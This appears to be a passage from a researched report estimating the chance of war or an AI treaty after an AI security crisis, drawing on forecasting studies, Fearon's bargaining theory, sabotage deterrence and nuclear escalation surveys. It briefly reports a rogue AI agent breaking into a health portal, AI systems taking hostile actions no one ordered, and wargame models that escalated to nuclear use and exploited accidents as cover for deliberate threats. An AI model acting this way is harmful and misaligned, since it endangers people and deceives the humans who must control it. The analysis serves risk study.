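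On questions that resolve within weeks or months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good humans. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, though the institute had to extrapolate from human forecasts made in 2024. In a more recent contest, described in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points.

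People disagree about how the models do it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes one older model, GPT-4.5, for producing forecasts that tracked the prediction-market prices it saw almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.994. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but Dominus (2026) raises a similar doubt in *The copier line*, calculating that by August none of 527 entrants on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market price they were given. The superforecasters' median hadn't either. If models get much of their accuracy from prices, they will probably do worse on the aftermath of an AI crisis, where there may be no active market.

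The dashboard's models search the web, so they could easily draw on published expert surveys. All four models come from two companies, and their training data presumably overlap. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four people who worked separately.

More capable models can be worse at some forecasts. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested models on simulated strategy games and epidemics in which growth accelerated and then suddenly stopped. The more capable models assigned a higher probability to continued growth, so the top end of their forecasts was too high. Steady growth followed by the same crash did not have this effect, and scoring the forecasts as answers to yes-or-no questions hid the problem. This is a reason for particular caution about the arms-race branch, because computing power for AI has grown very fast for years and a security crisis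 might interrupt that growth.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

All four methods can produce very small numbers, and such numbers need a correction. Suppose an analyst argues carefully that the chance of some disaster is one in a million. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the chance of the disaster if the argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

```
P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)
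```

Here X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound, and the upright line means "given". Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 per cent chance of the disaster. The first part is 0.000001 × 0.99, still about one in a million. The second is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The total is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the analyst's number, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a billion would hardly change the total.

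A 1 per cent chance of a flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite studies finding that hospital staff get drug doses wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though lives depend on it.

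Before an American particle collider opened, physicists calculated that its yearly chance of producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion. The argument needed about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is far more than two in a billion. The argument did have a gap, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. Two researchers pointed this out after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so the flaw was harmless, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

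*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist speaking about black holes at Europe's Large Hadron Collider mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one. The chance of a mistake in any human argument is far higher than that.

When an estimate is as low as one in a million, doubt about the argument behind it pushes the estimate up, because almost any other number is higher. With an estimate of 50 per cent, a mistake might just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Some risks can still be dismissed under this method, because a second argument that doesn't rely on the first reduces the chance that both are wrong. The safety case for the European collider used three arguments in this way.

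The correction matters for the four branches if someone claims that one of them is almost impossible. Arguments about what governments will do go wrong far more often than arguments in physics. Suppose an argument puts the chance of war after an AI crisis at one in 1,000, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, we might instead use the 8 per cent that Laplace's rule gives for ten peaceful cases. The total is then about 1.7 per cent, seventeen times the original estimate. Had the argument given 10 per cent, the correction would have barely changed it. A forecast well below 1 per cent for any of the branches therefore requires an unusually reliable argument, which would be hard to find.

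### Do the numbers only look precise?

Some critics think that putting a probability on such an event misleads people. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, a well-tested theory or a record of good forecasts, and that none of these exists for human extinction through AI. The essay calls the estimates that remain "feelings dressed up as numbers". A number looks like a measurement, so a minister may give it more weight than the same opinion in words. The essay argues that this is also a political problem, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept.

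Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, worries instead that an accurate number may leave out what matters. He retells the story of a computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but failed to ask whether people would use that power in the large mainframes it sold or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government could know the exact probability of war after an AI crisis and still prepare for the wrong kind of war.

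*The Probability Conflation* (2023) objects that a forecaster can be nearly right about whether a war will happen and still be wrong by any amount about how bad it will be, because a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. This applies to the war test used here. A 3 per cent probability of a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths is the same whether the likely toll is 2,000 or 20 million, so the size of the war needs a separate estimate.

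The usual reply is that people who have to decide can't wait for better numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials either when they warned against the launch that destroyed it in 1986. When doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to rough probabilities from expert judgement. A foreign ministry deciding whether to staff an AI hotline at night, for instance, acts on some view of how likely a crisis is, even if it is unwritten, and writing it down at least lets other people criticise it.

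The critics' case is also weaker for the four branches than for extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that uniqueness is a matter of degree. It quotes Tetlock on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but forecasters could still compare the case with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Wars, treaties and broken alliances have plenty of precedents, even if none followed an AI crisis. Forecasts of one-off political events can also build a track record. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* describes four tournaments that American intelligence funded from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on questions such as who would become president of Russia.

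It seems reasonable to put numbers on the branches, but the critics are right to object to the decimals. The dashboard reports "0.47 per cent", though its own models differ too much to support that precision. It would be more honest to give a range and the reasons for it, even if that looks less impressive.

### How accurate have such forecasts been?

The best evidence on long-range political forecasts comes from Tetlock and colleagues, who asked questions in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, and scored the answers in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where zero is perfect. On the spread of nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057, and the specialists also beat a rule that always predicted the base rate. On changes of borders, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092.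 Knowledge of a subject therefore sometimes improves forecasts over decades, but we can't assume that it will.

The study was small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. The researchers chose questions about slow-moving changes to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Events would move quickly in the months after an AI crisis, although two years is a much shorter horizon than 25.

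The study provides almost no evidence about very small probabilities. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought an event had a 2 per cent chance had to write zero. As a result, 65 per cent of all answers were zero. Judging forecasts of a rare event by a single outcome is also a problem. In 1997, specialists on nuclear proliferation gave an average of 5 per cent for the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13 per cent. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened, they would have scored worse and looked complacent, even though their reasoning would have been the same.

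A newer tournament included questions about AI itself. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which now have known answers. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the participants badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Individual forecasters also did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a good reason to ask more than one person. But the people who forecast well in the short run did not share a particular view about long-run dangers, so we can't use their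 record to decide whom to believe about catastrophe.

These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. For the four branches, "no change" means the ordinary outcome. Someone who always predicted it would probably be right most of the time, but would give no warning of the cases that matter most.

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) notes that good forecasters have mainly shown their skill on events with probabilities between about 5 and 95 per cent. Below that range, it is very hard to tell good forecasts from bad ones. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same except that it never goes below 1 per cent, so it exaggerates every smaller risk. It would take about a trillion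 forecasts to be confident of seeing the difference in their Brier scores. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proposes special tests for forecasts of extremes, because ordinary scores can't show whether such forecasts are reliable, but even these tests can't be run without some extreme events to check the forecasts against.

AI security crises won't quickly supply enough cases to test forecasts of what follows them. Suppose one forecaster gives each crisis a 1 per cent chance of leading to war, and another gives it 3 per cent. That is a large difference for a defence ministry. But after twenty independent crises, the first forecaster would put the chance that none had led to war at 82 per cent, and the second at 54 per cent. Both would consider no war the most likely result, so that result would do little to show which forecaster was right.

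## How likely is armed conflict after an AI security crisis?

We can't estimate the chance of war after an AI crisis from the historical record alone, so we also need to understand how wars start. War hurts both sides, and a government with a grievance can usually respond in a less damaging way. An AI crisis leads to war only if it weakens the reasons leaders normally have for avoiding war.

### Why states fight when both would lose

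The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of why states go to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states, North and South, dispute a territory worth 100. North would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. North can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and South 40 − 10 = 30. Both therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives North between 50 and 70. Such a split exists whenever war destroys value for the two sides, so an explanation of war has to cover why states sometimes fail to agree on one.

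One reason is private information. If North thinks it would win 80 per cent of the time, it will refuse anything below 70. If South puts North's chance at 50 per cent, it will offer no more than 60. They can't resolve this by sharing their estimates, because each gains by exaggerating its strength. AI probably makes this harder, since a government that proves it can break into its rival's networks also shows the rival what to repair.

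The other reason is that nobody can enforce the two sides' promises. Suppose the territory yields 10 a year for ten years, and South is about to finish an AI system that will cut North's chance of winning from 60 to 20 per cent within a year. A war now is still worth 50 to North. A war in a year would be worth 20 per cent of the remaining 90, minus 10, which is 8. To make waiting worthwhile, South would have to give North 42 in the first year, but the territory yields only 10. South could promise larger payments later, but North attacks now because South would have no reason to make them once it was stronger.

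If the same 40-point fall took ten years, at 4 points a year, a war after one year would be worth 56 per cent of 90, minus 10, or 40.4. South would then have to give up only 9.6 in the first year, which it can just afford. The same shift in power is therefore much more dangerous when it is fast. (Fearon also considers prizes that can't be divided, but doubts that they explain many wars, because states can usually trade something else.)

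An AI crisis could create either problem. After a cyberattack of unknown origin, each government has to guess what the other did and what it will do next. If a model is stolen, or an incident reveals how capable a rival's AI has become, leaders could conclude that their position is about to collapse.

### Retaliation for a cyberattack

This route follows the four steps described earlier: blame, a strike, a counter-strike and at least 1,000 deaths. It also requires that the cyberattack do so much harm that sanctions or a secret reply look inadequate, and that the victim's leaders believe the state they blame acted on purpose.

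Leaders can stop escalating at every step. The victim can wait for better evidence or reply with a cyberattack of its own. The accused state can open its records to investigators, or absorb a limited strike without answering it. After an exchange of fire, both can accept a ceasefire. The players in Smith and colleagues' exercises also found measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Those measures let a president respond without attacking anyone. But the players leaned towards more aggressive responses when they couldn't tell whether further attacks were coming, and in a real crisis leaders might not know for weeks.

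Two very different base rates are relevant to this route. In the International Crisis Behavior data, which Brecher and Wilkenfeld describe, roughly a fifth of the international crises since 1918 involved full-scale war. That rate is almost certainly too high for an AI crisis. Besides the problem with the definition, the data include crises that arose during wars, such as the one over Stalingrad.

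The record of cyber operations gives a much lower figure. Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11*, counted 110 cyber incidents between rival states and found that they were limited in scale. None is known to have brought an armed attack in return. If we treat the incidents as independent, Laplace's rule gives about a 1 per cent chance that the next one will bring an armed response. In survey experiments by Kreps and Schneider (2019), Americans were less willing to support force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with the same effects, which may be one reason for the restraint.

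The 1 per cent figure from the cyber record is probably too low, because an AI security crisis might kill dozens of people in a day. The nearest thing to an armed response to a cyberattack came in 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but fighting was already under way and Hamas is not a state. If leaders blame a deadly attack on a hostile government, the chance of war is probably between that 1 per cent and the 20 per cent in the crisis data.

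### Escalation that nobody ordered

A war could also begin with an act that no leader chose. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert argues that the Medicare breach raised the prospect of hostile acts by AI systems "without a political decision behind them". Analysts had worried about something similar for years. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses fears of "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons act faster than people can intervene, or planners follow AI recommendations whose reasoning they can't inspect.

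The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes a scenario that worries Tianjiao Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University. One country's defensive AI detects suspicious activity and responds automatically. The other country takes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. If the systems involved include a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide.

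This route also has several conditions:

1. An AI system does something that looks like an attack.
2. The other government can't find out in time that nobody ordered it.
3. That government, or one of its own automated systems, responds with force.
4. The first government treats the response as unprovoked and strikes back.
5. The fighting goes on after both sides have learned of the mistake.

The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. Once both governments know that the first act was an accident, much of the information problem disappears, and both still have strong reason to avoid war. An accidental clash therefore seems much more likely than an accidental war. The danger is that deaths in the clash give both sides a real grievance.

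A government can stop the sequence early by keeping a person in charge of any response that could kill. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, Jiang's counterpart in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts, argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategic infrastructure. A working incident channel would help with the second condition by letting one side explain what its system had done. But a deliberate attacker would also claim it was an accident. Whether the claim is true is private information of the kind Fearon describes, so the rival needs some other reason to believe it, such as a log it can check or a visible shutdown of the system.

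In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built this difficulty into simulated nuclear crises with AI models as the leaders. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. These accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and some players tried to exploit them. One reasoned that its accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats, since the opponent would see both as parts of a plan. A human government might be more willing to admit an accident, but its rival would still have to consider that the admission could be a trick.

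### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It is the clearest case of Fearon's unenforceable promise, and the one where AI might make the greatest difference. The usual concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks.

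Burdette and Demelash work for RAND, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. Turned into conditions for war, they look like this:

1. Leaders believe that a rival's AI will soon change the balance of power sharply and for good.
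2. They expect the stronger rival to attack them or make intolerable demands.
3. They believe that force would stop the project, or delay it for long enough to matter.
4. They expect the rival's reply to cost them less than falling behind.
5. The rival does reply, and the fighting grows into a war.

Leaders who reach the third condition can still try to catch up, steal the technology, or use sabotage that kills nobody. The rival can reduce the risk of conflict by offering guarantees before anyone attacks and by making an attack less useful. Clark quotes RAND's advice to build "dispersed, hardened, and redundant" data centres, so that no single strike could end a country's AI development.

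Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios of how these pressures could lead to war and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has more to fear, but it would be attacking a rival that might already be stronger, on uncertain evidence about technology that doesn't exist yet. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do. It may also think it could win with few losses, and that the opportunity won't last.

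This finding matters for crises that start with theft. If a rival steals the weights of the leading model, the victim may expect to lose its monopoly and consider destroying the computers that run the copy. But the thief could make further copies within hours, so the attack would probably fail to restore the monopoly unless the thief lacked the hardware to run them. A rogue agent that breaks into a health portal does not change the balance of power, so it could contribute to a preventive attack only by changing what leaders believe about the AI behind it.

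Leaders' beliefs about AI may decide whether a crisis leads to armed conflict. According to passages Clark quotes, a preventive attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. Clark notes that educating politicians about the power of future AI could therefore make them more inclined to attack. Karl Mueller similarly argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that fear of a disarming AI-enabled strike could lead to war even if such a strike were technically impossible.

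The probability of a preventive war depends partly on whether China would notice that an American project was close to such an advantage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that Chinese intelligence will follow American AI closely, because American companies probably can't keep their technical progress secret. But it also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If they are wrong, China might realise its danger too late to act, which would make a preventive war less likely.

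Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Mueller, disagree about whether faster progress would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, so a quick and open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and governments cut corners, which leads to worse accidents. In terms of Fearon's model, Kreps is worried about private information, but her remedy could make power shift faster, which is what makes promises fail. Openness without the speed would be better on both counts, if governments could agree to it.

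### Could threats of sabotage keep the peace?

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter one another by threatening each other's AI projects. They called the idea *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. No state would try to achieve AI dominance, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could start with covert interference in training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes it escalating from cyberattacks and corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip supplies. The arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can stop it.

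As precedents for sabotage, the same paper lists Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These show that states do sabotage dangerous technology, but they are weak evidence that sabotage keeps the peace. Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so neither case resembles an attack on the United States or China.

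Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Leaders also wouldn't know when to strike, because AI improves in many small steps and intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable. A country that moved fast enough might pass the danger point before anyone attacked. Each side would therefore watch the other with what an earlier critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), calls "an intensity verging on paranoia".

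Mazarr's best objection is that the proposal reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to do so. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence but warns that it could go wrong if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, leaving only the threat of missiles. Better computer security could therefore make war more likely unless the data centres also became harder to bomb.

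*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show what the Cold War had and an AI race might lack. A nuclear first strike becomes worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

```
V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π
```

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of making the attempt. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the prize must be worth about 12. With a 10 per cent chance, it must be worth 910. Deterrence holds because nobody expects to destroy a large, well-hidden arsenal.

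The paper argues that no such second strike protects the loser of a race to AGI, so waiting no longer guarantees survival. If the winner controls its AI, it dominates in every field, and if it loses control, the other side suffers too.

Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, disputes the facts behind such arguments. He thinks AGI will neither make a disarming strike reliable nor provide a perfect defence, because nobody could test such a plan realistically, and the defender can use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect them from networks. If he is right, π stays small. A country that lost the AI race could become poor and weak but would still be too dangerous to invade, which removes much of the motive for a desperate attack. His argument seems convincing for the next two years at least, because nuclear submarines and missiles change slowly, but it doesn't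 resolve Mueller's worry about leaders who believe otherwise.

Mazarr would rely on resilience instead of threats, as would Frelinger and Mueller (2026) in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Mazarr also proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. He expects AI to bring a long series of separate dangers, such as attacks on infrastructure and loss of control, before any single leap in power. Most AI security crises would fit that description, and striking a rival's data centres would be a poor response to them.

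### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of nuclear escalation provide the most direct numbers, although a war could easily pass 1,000 deaths without going nuclear. The most careful study, *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, Carnegie Endowment, 2025), used three one-day workshops in 2024 on possible conflicts between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Thirty-six people completed the exercise, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. At each workshop, participants considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, almost the same toll as the cyberattack in the RAND games.

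Participants estimated the chance of moving from each of these thresholds to the next: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on an American state. They could also add jumps that skipped thresholds. The researchers multiplied the conditional probabilities along each path to find the chance of reaching the last threshold.

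The answers differed enormously, and for one crisis with China, the estimates of all-out nuclear war were twenty orders of magnitude apart. If that crisis happened once a second, one participant's numbers would imply such a war after about eleven seconds, and another's after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Part of the gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10 per cent chance gets one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1 per cent gets one in ten billion. Kwong and colleagues think the disagreement over the China crisis is meaningful, though there may be little real difference between estimates that are both vanishingly small.

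Participants also disagreed about how a war would happen. Each typically attributed 70 to 75 per cent of the risk of all-out war to one of sixteen possible paths, but for every crisis the group's top choices included five to eight different paths. Expertise made no difference to the estimates. The study therefore gives no usable probability of war after an AI crisis, and it gives reason to doubt precise estimates from anyone else.

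Some of its results are more consistent. If an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, participants' estimates implied a 40 to 45 per cent chance that fewer than 100 people had died by then. So nuclear danger could arise long before the fighting counted as war under the definition used here. At the China workshop, some participants thought it mattered whether the first deaths were deliberate, which fits the RAND games, where blame was important.

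Forecasts can also change what they predict. Kwong and colleagues recount the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in 2022 American intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 per cent if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The estimate apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. A frightening estimate after an AI crisis might likewise make leaders more careful.

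Other surveys give single numbers for longer periods. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026) reports a 1.3 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030. The estimate rises to 3.4 per cent if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and falls to 1.1 per cent if it doesn't. These figures imply that forecasters gave such a deployment about a 9 per cent chance.

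For a broader survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Open Nuclear Network asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert gave 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, according to PR Newswire's *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace*. Spread evenly over two decades, those forecasts come to about 0.5 and 0.1 per cent for any two-year period. They give a rough probability for the worst wars, but not for a war that kills a few thousand soldiers.

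### Why wargames don't give probabilities

Researchers can use AI models to simulate a crisis many times, which might provide the missing statistics. Payne ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which have all since been replaced by newer models. Each model led a nuclear-armed superpower. Every turn, it announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

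In 95 per cent of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or preparations. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No player chose even a minimal concession. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war was rare, and a player chose it deliberately only once.

We can't read these percentages as forecasts, as GPT-5.2's figure shows. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, so its overall 64 per cent depends on how many games of each kind the tournament included. With no change in the model or the world, the figure might have been 100 per cent if Payne had set a deadline in every game.

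The scenarios also encouraged some of the behaviour they tested. In every game about a shift in power, players reasoned that they must act before the balance changed, but in at least one of those games they had been told that the opportunity might not come again. The results show that the models can follow Fearon's logic, but not that real leaders would face that situation. Models also aren't reliable substitutes for people. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

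Games with human players have a similar limitation. In October 2025, the Heritage Foundation ran an exercise on a war over Taiwan, followed by AI simulations, and found that a limited nuclear war could emerge from intense conventional fighting. Since the exercise started from a conflict between the two countries, it can't show how likely such a conflict is. In the RAND games, too, the designers chose the cyberattack and adjusted the scenario between runs. RAND uses such games to find out which factors matter, and a handful of runs may be enough for that.

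*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry over AGI as a series of choices by the United States and China. The dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its strategy alone. The option of pre-emptive strikes adds instability. These results depend on the values the model assigns to each outcome. If leaders fear war more than Root assumes, or can't carry out the sabotage, they may behave quite differently. Still, the model gives some reason to expect covert sabotage more often than bombing.

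### A range for war within two years

The probability of armed conflict depends most on whom leaders blame. The table divides crises into three groups and gives each a rough chance of war within two years, based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Whom leaders blame | Share of crises | Chance of war | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile state | 20% | 8% | 1.6% |
| Nobody yet, or they disagree | 30% | 3% | 0.9% |
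| A rogue agent, criminals or a friendly country's company | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| All crises | 100% | | 3.0% |

The 8 per cent estimate for a hostile state lies between the two base rates. Deaths would make war more likely than in the cyber record, but nuclear weapons and the many chances to stop make it much less likely than in the record of international crises. The estimates for the other two groups are above zero partly because the test counts any war between states involved in the crisis, even one that would have happened anyway. Hu and colleagues' forecast suggests that this background risk is not negligible. If one US–China war in four led to a nuclear exchange, their 1.3 per cent chance of an exchange would imply about a 5 per cent chance of war by 2030.

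A reasonable range for the chance of war is 1 to 7 per cent, and the best single guess is 3 per cent. If leaders blamed a hostile state in 40 per cent of crises instead of 20, and the rogue-agent group shrank to match, the overall chance would rise to 4.4 per cent. Raising the chance of war after such blame from 8 to 15 per cent would also give 4.4 per cent, and making both changes would give about 7 per cent. If each chance of war were a third as high, the overall chance would be 1 per cent.

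Preventive attack is the hardest part to fit into the table, because it depends less on blame than on what leaders expect to happen next. If a crisis convinced one government that its rival was months away from a permanent advantage, even 7 per cent might be too low. If leaders still expected gradual change, preventive attack would add very little to the risk of conflict. A crisis that also weakened an alliance could tempt an attacker for other reasons.

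An armed attack that stays below the threshold for war is considerably more likely than a war. If one clash in four grew into a war, a 3 per cent chance of war would imply about a 12 per cent chance of a clash.

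## How likely is a binding treaty?

Governments often agree on something after a frightening event, but they give up much less by promising to answer a hotline than by promising not to build something. The table sorts possible agreements by what they would require.

| Kind of agreement | What governments promise | Example | Meets the treaty test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | To keep a line open for emergencies | The US–China incident channel, agreed in September 2026 | No |
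| Political declaration | To follow shared principles, without legal force | The Bletchley Declaration on AI, 2023 | No |
| Notification duty | To tell other countries about an accident, as a legal obligation | The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents | No |
| Treaty that limits AI | Not to build or do certain things | None yet | Yes, once the United States and China are both parties |

A notification duty can be as legally binding as an arms treaty, but it leaves each country free to build whatever it likes.

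The United States and China have agreed to declarations fairly easily. Both were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to South China Morning Post's *AI deal shows China and US can work together*. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this was not a formal agreement. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI looks similar. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that nine days after the understanding, neither side had explained how it would work.

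### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Two international initiatives of November 2026 also belong near the declaration end of the scale. On 9 November French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories. Two weeks later Macron put the number of heads of state and government at 18 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

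The text commits AI developers to building ways to shut their models down, even during training. They will also support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much to their judgement. The signatories commit to sharing information and to early warning systems, and they see value in strengthening existing ways of reporting serious incidents. They leave open whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Versions of the text also differ on verification. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian version leaves it out. The omission hardly matters in a declaration, but "verification" could be the most important word in a treaty.

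At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight. He wants them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework might not be binding, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The UN's first government-level dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in July, wasn't intended to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online. On 24 November, Guterres did call for a legally binding agreement, but only on lethal autonomous weapons, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

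### How a shock can produce an agreement

The most encouraging precedent is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Because messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive, the two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line between their capitals. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect less than a year after the crisis. A similar agreement on AI that took effect as quickly would meet the treaty test with a year to spare.

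The Cuban missile crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to compromise. Their diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958 and already knew where they disagreed. The main obstacle was underground testing, because the Americans wanted more inspections on Soviet territory than Moscow would accept. The 1963 treaty left underground tests out. Each side could detect most other tests from a distance, so neither had to let inspectors in. Both kept testing underground, and the arms race continued.

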